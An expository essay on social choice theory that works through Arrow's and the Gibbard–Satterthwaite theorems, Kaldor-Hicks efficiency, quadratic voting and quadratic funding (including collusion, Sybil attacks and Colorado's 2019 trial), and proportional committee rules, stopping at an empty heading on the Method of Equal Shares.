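# Alternatives to the classic social-choice criteria in democratic mechanisms and AI alignment

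## The classic criteria and why no rule meets them all

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Economists and political scientists apply it to elections, committee votes, public budgets and the comparison of policies. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they train a model on the judgments of many people who disagree. The field goes back to eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet studied rival voting methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), writers in this tradition examined the properties of particular methods, whereas the economist Kenneth Arrow began in 1951 with the properties that an acceptable method should have. He showed that no method has all of them when there are three or more options.

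Every method of group decision therefore fails at least one of the classic criteria. Several recent voting mechanisms, and several ways of training AI systems on human judgments, deliberately give one up, for instance to count strong preferences more heavily or to guarantee minorities a share of the outcome. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the criterion requires.

### Rankings, utilities and comparisons between people

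An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice, ranking, score or lottery. Rules differ in the information they use. An ordinal ranking lists the options from best to worst without showing how far apart they are. A cardinal utility is a number that also measures strength of preference. Someone who values three options at 9, 4 and 1 prefers the first to the second more strongly than the second to the third. With either kind of information, weighing one person against another requires a further assumption, interpersonal comparison, that different people's gains, losses or levels of welfare can be measured on a common scale.

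Nineteenth-century utilitarians treated utility much like weight and so saw no difficulty in adding one person's to another's, as Allan Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. Most twentieth-century economists gave up the idea because nobody had found a way to test whether a person likes one thing five times as much as another. Arrow thought that even if someone could measure the strength of each person's preferences, there would be no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference. He therefore let his aggregation rules use only rankings.

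For example, a hundred people must choose one of three options, A, B and C, and they fall into three groups.

| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 people | 6 | 5 | 4 | A, B, C |
| 40 people | 1 | 9 | 4 | B, C, A |
| 9 people | 2 | 1 | 5 | C, A, B |
| Sum over all 100 | 364 | 624 | 409 | |
| Lowest value | 1 | 1 | 4 | |

The last column holds the ordinal information. The values in the three group rows are cardinal, and the bottom two rows are meaningful only if one person's 4 is comparable with another's.

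### Four criteria for rules that use rankings

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and the Condorcet criterion requires a rule to choose that option whenever it exists. In this example, A is the Condorcet winner. It beats B by 60 to 40, because the group of 9 sides with the group of 51, and it beats C by 51 to 49.

Unanimity, also called Pareto efficiency, requires the rule to rank one option above another if everyone strictly prefers it. Arrow thought that only someone with "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could dispute this. But unanimity seldom decides between options. In the example, people disagree about every pair, so unanimity excludes none of the three options.

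Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short, requires that the group's ranking of any two options depend only on how individuals rank those two against each other. If people change their opinions of C but everyone's ranking of A against B stays the same, the group's ranking of A against B must also stay the same. Pairwise majority voting meets this condition because it compares each pair of options using only individuals' rankings of that pair.

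Borda's method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. An option's Borda score is the average share of voters who prefer it to each other option. In the example, 40 people prefer B to A and 91 prefer B to C, so B scores 65.5 per cent and comes first, ahead of A with 55.5 per cent and C with 29 per cent. Suppose 21 of the 51 people who rank A first and B second now move B to last. Only 70 people then prefer B to C, so B's score falls to 55 per cent and A comes first, even though nobody has changed their preference between A and B.

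Whether this is a fault is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gerry Mackie's example of the 2000 American presidential election. It seems right that the ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush should not depend on what voters think of Abraham Lincoln. But independence also rules out considering what they think of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose place in a voter's ranking might carry useful information about the other two.

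The fourth criterion is strategy-proofness, which a rule meets if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Borda's method fails this too, for a related reason. Suppose 20 of the 51 people really did rank B last. A and B would then tie at 55.5 per cent, and one more of the 51, who sincerely puts B second, could make A win by ranking B last on the ballot. Borda reportedly told critics who raised this problem that his scheme was for honest people.

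### Condorcet's cycle

There may be no Condorcet winner. Suppose voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which every option loses to another.

A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of votes. If the group first votes on B against C and then puts the winner up against A, A wins. If it starts with A against B, C wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

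The hundred-person example contains the same three rankings in unequal numbers and narrowly avoids a cycle. If two of the 51 people switched to the ranking held by the group of 9, C would beat A by 51 to 49, while A would still beat B and B would still beat C. Cycles seem to be fairly uncommon in real elections, with estimates ranging from about 1 to 10 per cent of races.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that with at least three options and at least two people, no rule, majority voting or any other, meets all five of his conditions. The rule must accept every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties; for three people and three options there are 2,197 combinations. It must always return a ranking of the options without cycles, which majority voting fails to do. It must satisfy unanimity and independence. And it must have no dictator, meaning a person whose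 strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else thinks.

*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni 2024) gives an unusually clear explanation of why no rule meets all the criteria. With three voters, three options and no ties, there are 216 possible profiles (combinations of individual rankings), and more than 10<sup>168</sup> ways of assigning a group ranking to each. Independence removes nearly all of them, because the rule has to settle every pair of options separately. The rule also has to treat all pairs alike. If it resolved the same split of opinion one way for A and B and another way for B and C, a profile in which everybody agrees about the remaining pair would produce a contradiction. Unanimity settles the cases in which all three voters agree. The rule then only has to specify, for each voter, whether that voter gets their way when the other two disagree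 with them. These three yes-or-no answers make eight possible rules, which are easy to check one by one.

- If no voter wins alone, the rule is majority voting, and Condorcet's three voters produce a cycle.
- If every voter wins alone, the minority always prevails, and the same three voters produce a cycle running the other way.
- If exactly two voters win alone, say 1 and 2, let voter 1 rank the options C, A, B, voter 2 B, C, A, and voter 3 C, B, A. Voter 1 is alone in preferring A to B, and wins. Voter 2 is alone in preferring B to C, and wins. Everyone prefers C to A. The result is a cycle, and the same construction defeats all three rules of this kind.
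- If exactly one voter wins alone, that voter wins every disagreement and is a dictator. The three rules of this kind never produce a cycle.

The argument carries over to any number of voters. Some group wins against everybody else and has no smaller winning group inside it. If it has several members, we can split it into two parts. Neither part wins alone, so each loses to the rest of the electorate. The two parts and the outsiders are then three blocs, any two of which defeat the third, and giving them the rankings of Condorcet's three voters produces his cycle. If the group is a single person who is not a dictator, some other group can win against that person's opposition, and the construction with voters 1 and 2 applies.

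Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extended this approach to rankings with ties. They proved that any rule meeting Arrow's other conditions must, for some profile, produce a cycle that runs through every option. Such a cycle leaves no information about an overall ranking, whereas a cycle among only three options could still leave a fourth that the group prefers to all of them.

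Arrow called his conditions value judgments, and each can be relaxed. Some relaxations gain little. One is to require transitivity only of the group's strict preferences, and not of its ties, so that a group which prefers A to B and B to C must still prefer A to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions are kept, this adds only oligarchies, in which the group adopts every strict preference shared by all members of a fixed set of people, and each member can veto a group preference that opposes their own. Restricting the preferences voters may have works better. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting yields a proper ranking when an odd number of voters judge options along a single line, such as left to right or cheap to expensive, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. The median voter's favourite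 then wins. The hundred-person example has no such line, because every option is somebody's last choice and the middle option on a line never is.

A rule can also avoid Arrow's impossibility by using more information than rankings. If voters grade options, for example as good, acceptable or poor, a rule that ranks the options by their median grade meets suitably restated versions of all Arrow's conditions, but this approach fails if people mean very different things by the same grade. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that an impossibility remains even with cardinal utilities, unless they can be compared between people. Such comparisons make many rules available, including the utilitarian rule, which chooses the option with the largest sum of utilities.

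### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Some voting rules are strategy-proof. Nisarg Shah's lecture slides give two examples: let one fixed voter choose (a dictatorship), or always choose the same option regardless of the votes. Majority voting between two options is also strategy-proof, and much more attractive. With three or more options, no attractive deterministic rule, meaning one that doesn't use chance, is strategy-proof. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that a deterministic strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship if there are at least three options, voters may rank them in any order, and every option wins under some combination of votes.

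The reason is that strategy-proofness implies a form of independence. Suppose A wins, and one voter then changes their ranking without letting any option climb past A. Under a strategy-proof rule A must still win, a property called monotonicity. If B won instead, the rule would be open to manipulation. A voter who originally ranked B above A could have gained by falsely reporting the new ranking. A voter who originally ranked A above B still does, and could now gain by falsely reporting the old one. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) includes a proof that a rule satisfies monotonicity and unanimity exactly when it is strategy-proof and every option can win.

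Suppose each person ranks A against B the same way in two profiles, but A wins in the first and B wins in the second. If we move A and B to the top of everyone's ranking in both profiles, keeping their relative order, and give each person's remaining options the same order in both, the two profiles become identical. No option has moved past A in the first profile or past B in the second, so by monotonicity A still wins in the first and B in the second. This is a contradiction, because identical profiles must have the same winner. The contest between A and B therefore depends only on how people rank A against B, as Arrow's independence condition requires.

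From this point Arrow's reasoning applies again. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) applies it using decisive groups, which can secure any option if all their members put it first. Every decisive group of several people contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive person. Reny (2001) printed proofs of the two theorems side by side, with identical steps.

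Both results show only that some profile exists in which a rule fails a criterion or a voter gains by misreporting their preferences. They do not establish how often such profiles arise or how much a voter would need to know about other people's ballots to exploit one.

### Kaldor-Hicks efficiency

The remaining classic criterion comes from welfare economics and uses money values instead of rankings. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and almost no real policy qualifies. The repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846 made bread cheaper but hurt landowners, so an economist restricted to Pareto improvements could not recommend it. The economist John Hicks feared that such caution would be "very conducive to the euthanasia of our science", as quoted in Interfluidity's blog series *Welfare economics*.

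In 1939 Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor, another economist, each proposed a weaker test. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement is a change whose winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so. Suppose the values in the hundred-person example are sums of money. A move from A to B gives 40 people 8 each and costs the other 60 people 1 each. If each winner paid 1.50, the 60 raised would cover all the losses, and each winner would keep 6.50. The move therefore passes the test, even though a majority of 60 to 40 opposes it.

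The obvious objection to the Kaldor-Hicks test is that it doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers. Kaldor held that it was enough to show that compensation was possible, and that whether landlords should receive any was a political question on which an economist had no special authority. But if the winners did fully compensate the losers, the change and the payments together would be a Pareto improvement, which the older criterion would already approve, so the Kaldor-Hicks test only makes a difference when the losers remain worse off. The amount people would pay also depends on their wealth and not only on how much they care, since a rich person can offer more than a poor one for the same benefit.

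In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a logical problem with the test, which can approve a change and then approve its reversal. He used a diagram, but a numerical example works too. Adam and Eve consume bread and wine. Adam values a loaf at 2 and a bottle at 1, and Eve values a bottle at 2 and a loaf at 1. These numbers express only the rate at which each person would trade bread for wine, and the example never compares Adam's numbers with Eve's.

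| Policy | Adam has | Eve has | Adam's value | Eve's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy (3 loaves, 1 bottle) | 1 loaf | 2 loaves, 1 bottle | 2 | 4 |
| Second policy (1 loaf, 3 bottles) | 1 loaf, 2 bottles | 1 bottle | 4 | 2 |

Moving from the first policy to the second benefits Adam and harms Eve. The move passes the test because Adam could give Eve one bottle, which would return her to 4 and leave him with 3, more than the 2 he started with. Moving back benefits Eve and harms Adam, but it also passes because Eve could give Adam one loaf, which would return him to 4 and leave her with 3, again more than she started with. Scitovsky called such a result absurd and proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails.

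Scholars disagree about how much this reversal matters in practice. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* recounts how lawyers and philosophers have used it to attack cost-benefit analysis in general. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, replied that reversals are severely limited, partly because compensation has transaction costs that the winners' gains would also have to cover. Feldman, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, is more pessimistic about the theory, though he points out that no reversal can occur when there is only one good, such as money, or when relative prices stay the same. Outside such special cases, the usual money measure is worse than the test it stands in for. That measure adds up the most that each winner could pay after the change without ending up worse off than before,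 and subtracts what each loser would need to be as well off as before. When an economy moves from one efficient allocation to another, the total is never negative and is generally positive, so the measure tends to favour both the move and its reverse. The test therefore seems most reliable for small projects that barely change prices, and least reliable for reforms that change the whole economy.

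### Three criteria and three winners

In the hundred-person example, A is the Condorcet winner, B has the largest sum, and C is the maximin choice. Maximin chooses the option under which the worst-off person or group does best. Nobody values C at less than 4, whereas A and B each leave some people with 1. People have long disagreed about whether the worst-off should have that kind of priority. All three choices respect unanimity, but a group that must pick one option cannot satisfy the Condorcet, largest-sum and maximin criteria at once.

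The choices differ because the criteria measure different things. No majority would replace A with another option, B creates the most total value, and C has the highest minimum value. The criteria also depend on different information. Dividing every value held by the 40 people by ten leaves each person's ranking and relative strengths of preference unchanged, so A is still the Condorcet winner. But A now also has the largest sum (328, against 300 for B and 265 for C), and the maximin choice becomes B, whose lowest value is 0.9, against 0.4 for C and 0.1 for A. Arrow's doubts about comparing one person's values with another's therefore apply to the sum and the minimum but not to the Condorcet criterion.

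So a rule that chooses B has not simply failed to find A. Someone who objects to B can argue that the comparisons behind its large sum are unreliable, or that this group had good reason to want a majority decision, and either may be right. Pointing out that the rule fails the Condorcet criterion adds nothing to those arguments. Failing a criterion would be grounds for objection if the rule gained nothing in return.

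The Condorcet criterion ignores how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Suppose a move to B would make 60 people lose 1 each and 40 people gain 8 each. Under majority voting the 60 outvote the 40, and a ranked ballot gives the 40 no way to report that they have more at stake.

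## Letting voters show how strongly they care: quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people cast more than one vote on a question, but v votes cost v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The side with more votes wins. The credits may be real money or part of a budget that every voter receives free. Either way, the 40 people in the hundred-person example who have far more at stake between A and B can show it if they are willing to spend the credits.

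The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl write in *Quadratic voting and the public good* that the method builds on work by Groves and Ledyard (1977) and by Hylland and Zeckhauser (1980), who had proposed similar prices for public goods. Weyl adapted the method to decisions between two options, and he and Posner then proposed it for democratic politics in *Voting Squared* (2015). By then they had also founded a start-up to sell quadratic voting. Weyl also co-wrote much of the favourable evidence discussed below, which is relevant when weighing it.

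### Why the price is a square

Suppose each point of value in the hundred-person example is worth 100 credits. A win for A is then worth 100 credits to each of the 60 people who prefer A, and a win for B is worth 800 credits to each of the 40 who prefer B. Suppose also that everyone thinks one more vote has a 2 per cent chance of changing the result.

Each supporter of A values an extra vote at 2 credits. The first vote costs 1 credit and the second would cost 3 more, so each buys one. Each supporter of B values an extra vote at 16 credits and buys eight, because the eighth costs 15 credits and a ninth would cost 17. B wins by 320 votes to 60, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A.

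More generally, suppose a voter values getting their way at u, and an extra vote has probability p of changing the result. An extra vote is worth pu to them. Since v votes cost v², the marginal cost of a vote is 2v. The voter buys votes until 2v = pu, which gives v = pu/2. If p is the same for everybody, the number of votes each person buys is proportional to u, and the side with the larger total value wins. Between two options, quadratic voting therefore follows the utilitarian rule and gives up the Condorcet criterion.

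Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, proved that no other pricing rule guarantees this. If v votes cost v<sup>a</sup>, the number a person buys is proportional to u<sup>1/(a−1)</sup>, where u is how strongly they care. When a is 3, a person who cares eight times as much as another buys only 2.8 times as many votes. When a is 1.5, they buy 64 times as many. As the price approaches a flat rate per vote, the voter who cares most decides the outcome alone. As the price becomes extremely steep, everyone buys one vote and the result is majority rule.

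### What happens when voters reason strategically

The derivation depends on everyone having the same p, and there is no obvious reason why they should. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, dropped that assumption. In their model, each voter knows their own value and the distribution that everyone else's values are drawn from, and the outcome shifts gradually near a tie. They found that in equilibrium, where no voter could do better by buying a different number of votes, p is not the same for everyone.

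If the values for and against average out to zero, the shortcut is nearly right. Votes are then almost proportional to values, and the discrepancy shrinks as the electorate grows.

If the average voter favours one side, say B, most people can end up buying only a tiny number of votes, on the order of 1/N in an electorate of N, still roughly in proportion to their values. B's lead then settles near a fixed level. If it were lower, many supporters of A would find it worth paying to overturn the result on their own. If it were much higher, nobody could profitably overturn it, so an extra vote would have almost no chance of mattering and B's supporters would stop paying. At the fixed level, only a voter with very nearly the strongest possible preference for A will buy enough votes to reverse the result alone.

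When an electorate contains such an extremist, the wrong side wins. But the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/N, so the expected welfare loss approaches zero as the electorate grows, even though the simple derivation is wrong. For smaller electorates, Lalley and Weyl cite numerical work by Bharat Chandar and Weyl, who found that quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few per cent of the achievable welfare, whereas one person, one vote could lose nearly all of it.

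### Money and equal credits

When voters pay in money, u is the amount a voter would pay to get their way. If B wins, its supporters would have paid more in total for B than its opponents would have paid for A, so the move from A to B is, at least approximately, a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. The usual design shares the proceeds among all the voters rather than directing them to the people the decision harmed.

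Giving voters equal credits removes the link between quadratic voting and Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, because voters can't use the credits outside the ballot. The number of credits someone spends on a question shows what they are giving up on other questions, not how much money they could pay or would accept.

Suppose each of the hundred people receives 100 credits that expire after the ballot. If A against B is the only question, nobody has a reason to save credits, so everyone casts ten votes and A wins by 600 to 400, in line with the majority. Now add a second question, and suppose a vote is equally likely to matter on both. The 40 care 8 about A against B and 1 about the second question, so each casts 9.9 votes for B. If the 60 care 1 about A against B and 8 about the second question, each casts only 1.2 votes for A, and B wins by 397 to 74. But if the 60 care only 1 about the second question,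 A wins by 424 to 397 even though nobody's stake in A against B has changed, because the 60 now split their credits evenly and cast 7.1 votes each for A.

Lalley and Weyl's version avoids part of this problem. Their voters save credits for a long series of minor decisions, so an unspent credit keeps its value. They also assume that society considers the initial division of credits fair, meaning that the best outcome is the one with the largest total value measured in credits. The credit version is therefore efficient partly by definition. If everyone has the same budget, a person who cares twice as much as everyone else about every question gets no more influence than anyone else.

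Equal budgets may also be justified by an ideal of equal influence, rather than by the greatest total benefit. Braverman (2021), in *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money*, studied a related scheme in which people give up tokens for the loss their influence causes others. If the procedure converges, everyone who has used up their budget has caused others the same average loss, and in that sense has had equal influence.

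Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, analysed a version in which voters spread a fixed budget of credits over several options, for or against, and the option with the highest total wins. It can reject an option that most people rank first, which they count as an advantage. It is not strategy-proof, because a voter may do better by giving more votes to another option than to their favourite. Georgescu and colleagues also say it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but their definition assumes that when a new option appears, only the votes for that option change. A voter who has already spent the whole budget would have to take credits from other options to vote on the new one.

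### Wealth and political equality

Votes that cost money favour the rich, as the Kaldor-Hicks test does. Suppose the 40 are poorer, so that money matters six times as much to each of them as to each of the 60. Each of the 40 now pays only 1.33 instead of 8. The totals become 53 for B and 60 for A, so A wins even though B would still do more good.

Unequal wealth distorts the result more when rich and poor voters want different things. If their preferences are similar, the distortion largely cancels out, and quadratic voting may still improve on majority rule. If a poor majority opposes a rich minority, majority rule may produce greater total welfare. Lalley and Weyl accept that using real money may be unjust when wealth is unequal. Giving every voter the same number of credits removes the problem.

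Another objection applies even if everyone is equally rich. Citizens arguably have equal claims on a public decision, much as joint owners have equal claims on a house, which one of them cannot take over by wanting it more. Equal credits partly answer this objection, because everyone starts with the same influence and must give up some say on one question to have more on another. The answer works less well for a question like going to war, where a person might reasonably insist on an equal say however they used their other votes.

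Quadratic voting also doesn't measure why voters care. Its supporters have used same-sex marriage as an example, since a minority that cared intensely could have bought enough votes to legalise it. But an equally intense minority could have kept it illegal for the same price. *Marginal Revolution*'s *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (2015) welcomes the mechanism as a new idea in economic theory but argues that formal efficiency is too narrow a standard for judging political processes.

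### Collusion and split identities

Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people can get more votes for the same money by splitting the purchase among several buyers. *Quadratic Voting and Collusion* describes two friends with $100 each, one of whom cares only about cause A and the other only about cause B. If each spends everything on their own cause, each cause gets ten votes. If each instead spends $50 on A and $50 on B, each cause gets 14.1. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) derives the same gain, a factor of √2, for two colluding voters in a programme that funds projects on the blockchain network Optimism. By the same arithmetic, 100 colluding people with 100 separate causes could get ten times as many votes for each cause.

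A commenter in the discussion of *Quadratic Voting and Collusion* is partly right that this is ordinary coalition politics, like the alliance between the Teamsters union and the civil rights movement. But in an ordinary election a coalition of 100 people has 100 votes however cleverly it organises, whereas under quadratic voting it can gain votes by organising. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* also identifies collusion as a bigger problem under quadratic voting than under ordinary voting.

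A better reply is that collusion is hard to sustain. With a secret ballot, either friend can take the other's help and then spend the whole $100 on their own cause. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) used approximations to study how well the method withstands such problems. Lalley and Weyl report that he rarely found more than a very small welfare loss. Georgescu and colleagues point out that his analysis assumes colluders want to maximise their joint benefit, even if some of them pay more. They think it more realistic to require that no member lose by joining, which rules out some schemes but not the two friends' bargain.

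One person can also get the benefits of collusion by opening several accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) considers blockchain votes in which someone who commits w tokens gets √w votes. Dividing the tokens equally among n accounts multiplies the votes by √n. A holder of 100 tokens therefore has 10 votes with one account and 100 votes with 100 accounts. If every holder puts one token in each account, votes are proportional to wealth again.

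This requires no trust between people, so organisers have to defend against it by checking identities in some way. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) describes how the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin asks users to link social media accounts and pay some tokens, which makes extra identities harder to create but doesn't rule them out. The problem hardly arises where the organisers already know who the voters are, as in a legislature.

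### Whether people vote as the theory predicts

Few people could estimate their chance of swaying a large election. In Lalley and Weyl's equilibrium, most voters in a big electorate buy only a tiny fraction of a vote. Their incentives are so weak that anger, habit or loyalty could easily matter more. For similar reasons, Kaplow and Kominers (2017) argued that social and psychological forces would most plausibly determine how people vote, and that their behaviour would show few of the features the equilibrium analysis emphasises.

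But the method only needs votes to be roughly proportional to people's stakes, and errors unrelated to those stakes tend to cancel out. In the hundred-person example, B still wins unless its supporters think a vote is less than about a fifth as likely to matter as A's supporters think it is. Errors shared by one whole side are more dangerous. For example, a minority that has always lost might believe voting is pointless and so buy too few votes.

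Laboratory evidence is fairly encouraging. Lalley and Weyl summarise experiments in which participants did not play the predicted equilibrium, but their votes were generally proportional to their values, with some noise, and the outcomes were much closer to optimal than under one person, one vote. They also report that in early survey studies, quadratic voting measured preferences better than existing methods. They considered high-stakes political use far more speculative and advised against it until more small-scale trials had been done.

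### The Colorado House Democrats

In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House tried quadratic voting when more than 100 bills, with a combined cost of over $120 million, were competing for about $40 million (The Colorado Sun, 2019). They voted anonymously by computer. The year before, each of them had received 15 votes to give to 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats defend use of secret ballots at the Capitol* (2023) describes a later version in which each lawmaker had 99 credits, enough for nine votes on one bill with 18 credits left over.

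The 2019 ballot produced a clear order, with a bill on the gender pay gap first and five health care bills in the top ten. Hansen thought the method had captured the intensity of his colleagues' preferences with less noise, though he said they would have funded many of the bills under any procedure. Party leaders still settled much of the final list and included some low-ranked bills they considered too important to leave out. The state Senate's Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, which Senator Rachel Zenzinger found more straightforward. Because the two groups used different methods on different sets of familiar bills, the trial doesn't establish which method worked better.

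Two of the session's most significant measures, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, received few votes. According to Hansen, lawmakers did not waste credits on bills that were certain to receive money anyway. If so, they behaved as the theory predicts. Votes are proportional to pu, the chance of making a difference multiplied by the stake. The totals are therefore not a reliable list of priorities, since a low total may mean either that a bill is unimportant or that everyone expects it to pass.

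The experiment ended because the ballots were secret. RadicalxChange, the organisation that ran them, destroyed the individual score sheets after adding them up. Lawmakers first released results in 2023. The public could then see how Democrats had ranked 140 bills but not who had voted for what, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers block effort to require public access to secret survey results* (2023). The following January, a judge called quadratic voting lawful in itself and "a useful tool" in Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024). But he held that the anonymous ballot was a meeting under the state's open meetings law, because lawmakers were using it to shape public policy. He barred the use of quadratic voting "without full transparency", Roberts reported in *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings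 law*. By April the Democrats had replaced it with another process, according to Goodland in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*.

The ruling shows why it is difficult for any elected body to decide whether quadratic votes should be secret. Hansen valued anonymity because it freed lawmakers from pressure, and secrecy also makes it harder for colluders to check that their partners kept a bargain. But voters have a strong claim to know how their representatives used their influence.

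### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding applies the same mathematics to donations. A sponsor adds to people's gifts so that a project receives the square of the sum of their square roots:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts. A project that receives one gift of $100 gets $100 and no subsidy, whereas a project that receives 100 gifts of $1 gets $10,000. Gitcoin, which raises money for open-source software and other public goods, has used the formula in funding rounds. Each round has a fixed subsidy pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000, so Gitcoin scales the subsidies to fit.

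*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) explains why the formula should work and why it often didn't. A selfish donor gives until their own benefit from another dollar of funding equals the square root of their contribution divided by the sum of everyone's square roots. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so in equilibrium another dollar of funding brings one dollar of total benefit, which makes the level of funding efficient.

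If donors also care about one another, they give partly for the sake of people whose benefits the formula has already counted, and the project gets too much. With a fixed pool, the excess comes out of other projects' subsidies. Miller and colleagues imagine one project that benefits two people and another that benefits one person, whose many friends all donate on that person's behalf. As the number of friends grows, the second project ends up with the entire pool. This can happen without cheating, although colluders and people with several accounts can exploit the same weakness.

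Their remedy, connection-oriented quadratic funding, bases the subsidy on agreement between groups rather than between individual donors. The ordinary subsidy is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all ordered pairs of different donors. For each pair of groups, the new formula totals the gifts from people who belong only to the first group and, separately, the gifts from people who belong only to the second, weighted by strength of membership. It then takes the square root of the product of the two totals. If either total is zero, that pair adds nothing to the subsidy.

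Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated everyone who gave to the same project as a group. A hundred accounts that donate only to one project therefore earn it no subsidy. A patient fraudster could still make the accounts look different by spreading small gifts across other projects. One organiser complained that the rule can also penalise honest donors who independently choose the same set of good projects, because they look like a single bloc.

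Between late 2023 and the 2025 study, organisers used the new formula, or a blend of it with the old one, in 32 of 38 Gitcoin rounds. Those 32 rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer organisers. Six had found that the old formula favoured popular projects too heavily, and all eight thought the new one distributed money better. Half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since a small donation no longer guaranteed a large subsidy. In simulations with 25 donors in five groups, the new formula produced at least as much welfare as the old one. However, the formula's designers also ran the study, and neither the interviews nor the adoption figures measure whether the projects that gained money did more good than those that lost it.

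## Guaranteeing each group a share of the outcome

When a group chooses many things at once, a majority can win all of them. Suppose a city has 100,000 to spend and each project costs 10,000. The ballot has at least ten northern projects and ten southern ones. Sixty voters approve all the northern projects and none of the southern ones, and 40 do the reverse. If the city funds the projects with the most approvals, all ten will be in the north. Maximising the total number of approvals has the same result, because each northern project adds 60 and each southern one adds only 40. Voting on whole lists of projects wouldn't help the south, since a list of ten northern projects would beat any list that included a southern one by 60 to 40.

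Cities face this problem in participatory budgeting, where residents propose public projects and vote on which to fund. Porto Alegre in Brazil began the practice in 1989 (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*). Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Some divide the budget between districts first, as Zurich did in 2021, but this protects only groups that live in the same place and that the organisers can identify in advance. Proportional voting rules instead use the ballots to identify groups, so cyclists or parents of small children can also get a share of the budget that matches their numbers.

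### Justified representation

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposes two tests for committees elected by approval ballots, on which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. If n voters fill k seats, each seat corresponds to n/k voters. A committee passes one of the tests, justified representation, if every group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate includes at least one voter who approves a winner.

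In the city, ten projects take the place of ten seats, so n/k is 10. The all-northern list fails because the 40 southern voters agree with one another and none of them gets anything. But replacing one northern project with a southern one would be enough to pass, even though the southern voters' share of the electorate corresponds to four projects.

Extended justified representation guarantees more representation to larger groups. For every whole number ℓ up to k, if at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of those voters must approve ℓ or more of the winners. Here, the 60 northern voters are enough to meet this threshold for ℓ = 6, and the 40 southern voters for ℓ = 4. Because everyone within a group has the same ballot, the only lists that pass have six northern and four southern projects.

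The requirement is for only one satisfied member per group because satisfying every member can be impossible. Suppose eight voters fill three seats from candidates a, b, c and d. Four of the voters approve one candidate each, all different, and the other four approve the pairs {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d} and {d, a}, one pair each. Every candidate has three supporters, more than the 8/3 needed, so each candidate's supporters qualify as a group. Satisfying all the members of these groups would take four seats, because each candidate is the only one that some voter approves, and there are only three.

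Proportional approval voting, which the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, passes the extended test. A voter with one approved winner counts for 1, a voter with two for 1 + 1/2, a voter with three for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, and so on. The committee with the largest total wins. In the city, the sixth northern project adds 60/6 = 10 to the total, and the fourth southern project adds 40/4 = 10. A seventh northern project would add 60/7, about 8.6, so replacing a southern project with it would lower the total.

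Aziz and colleagues proved that Thiele's rule always provides extended justified representation and that no other sequence of weights does. If a group of ℓ × n/k voters had fewer than ℓ approved winners each, adding another candidate they all approve would raise the total by at least n/k. The k winners together contribute at most n, so at least one of them contributes n/k or less, and replacing that winner with the new candidate would raise the total, though exact ties need a little more care. But finding the best committee can take a computer impractically long when there are many candidates.

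### The Method of Equal Shares

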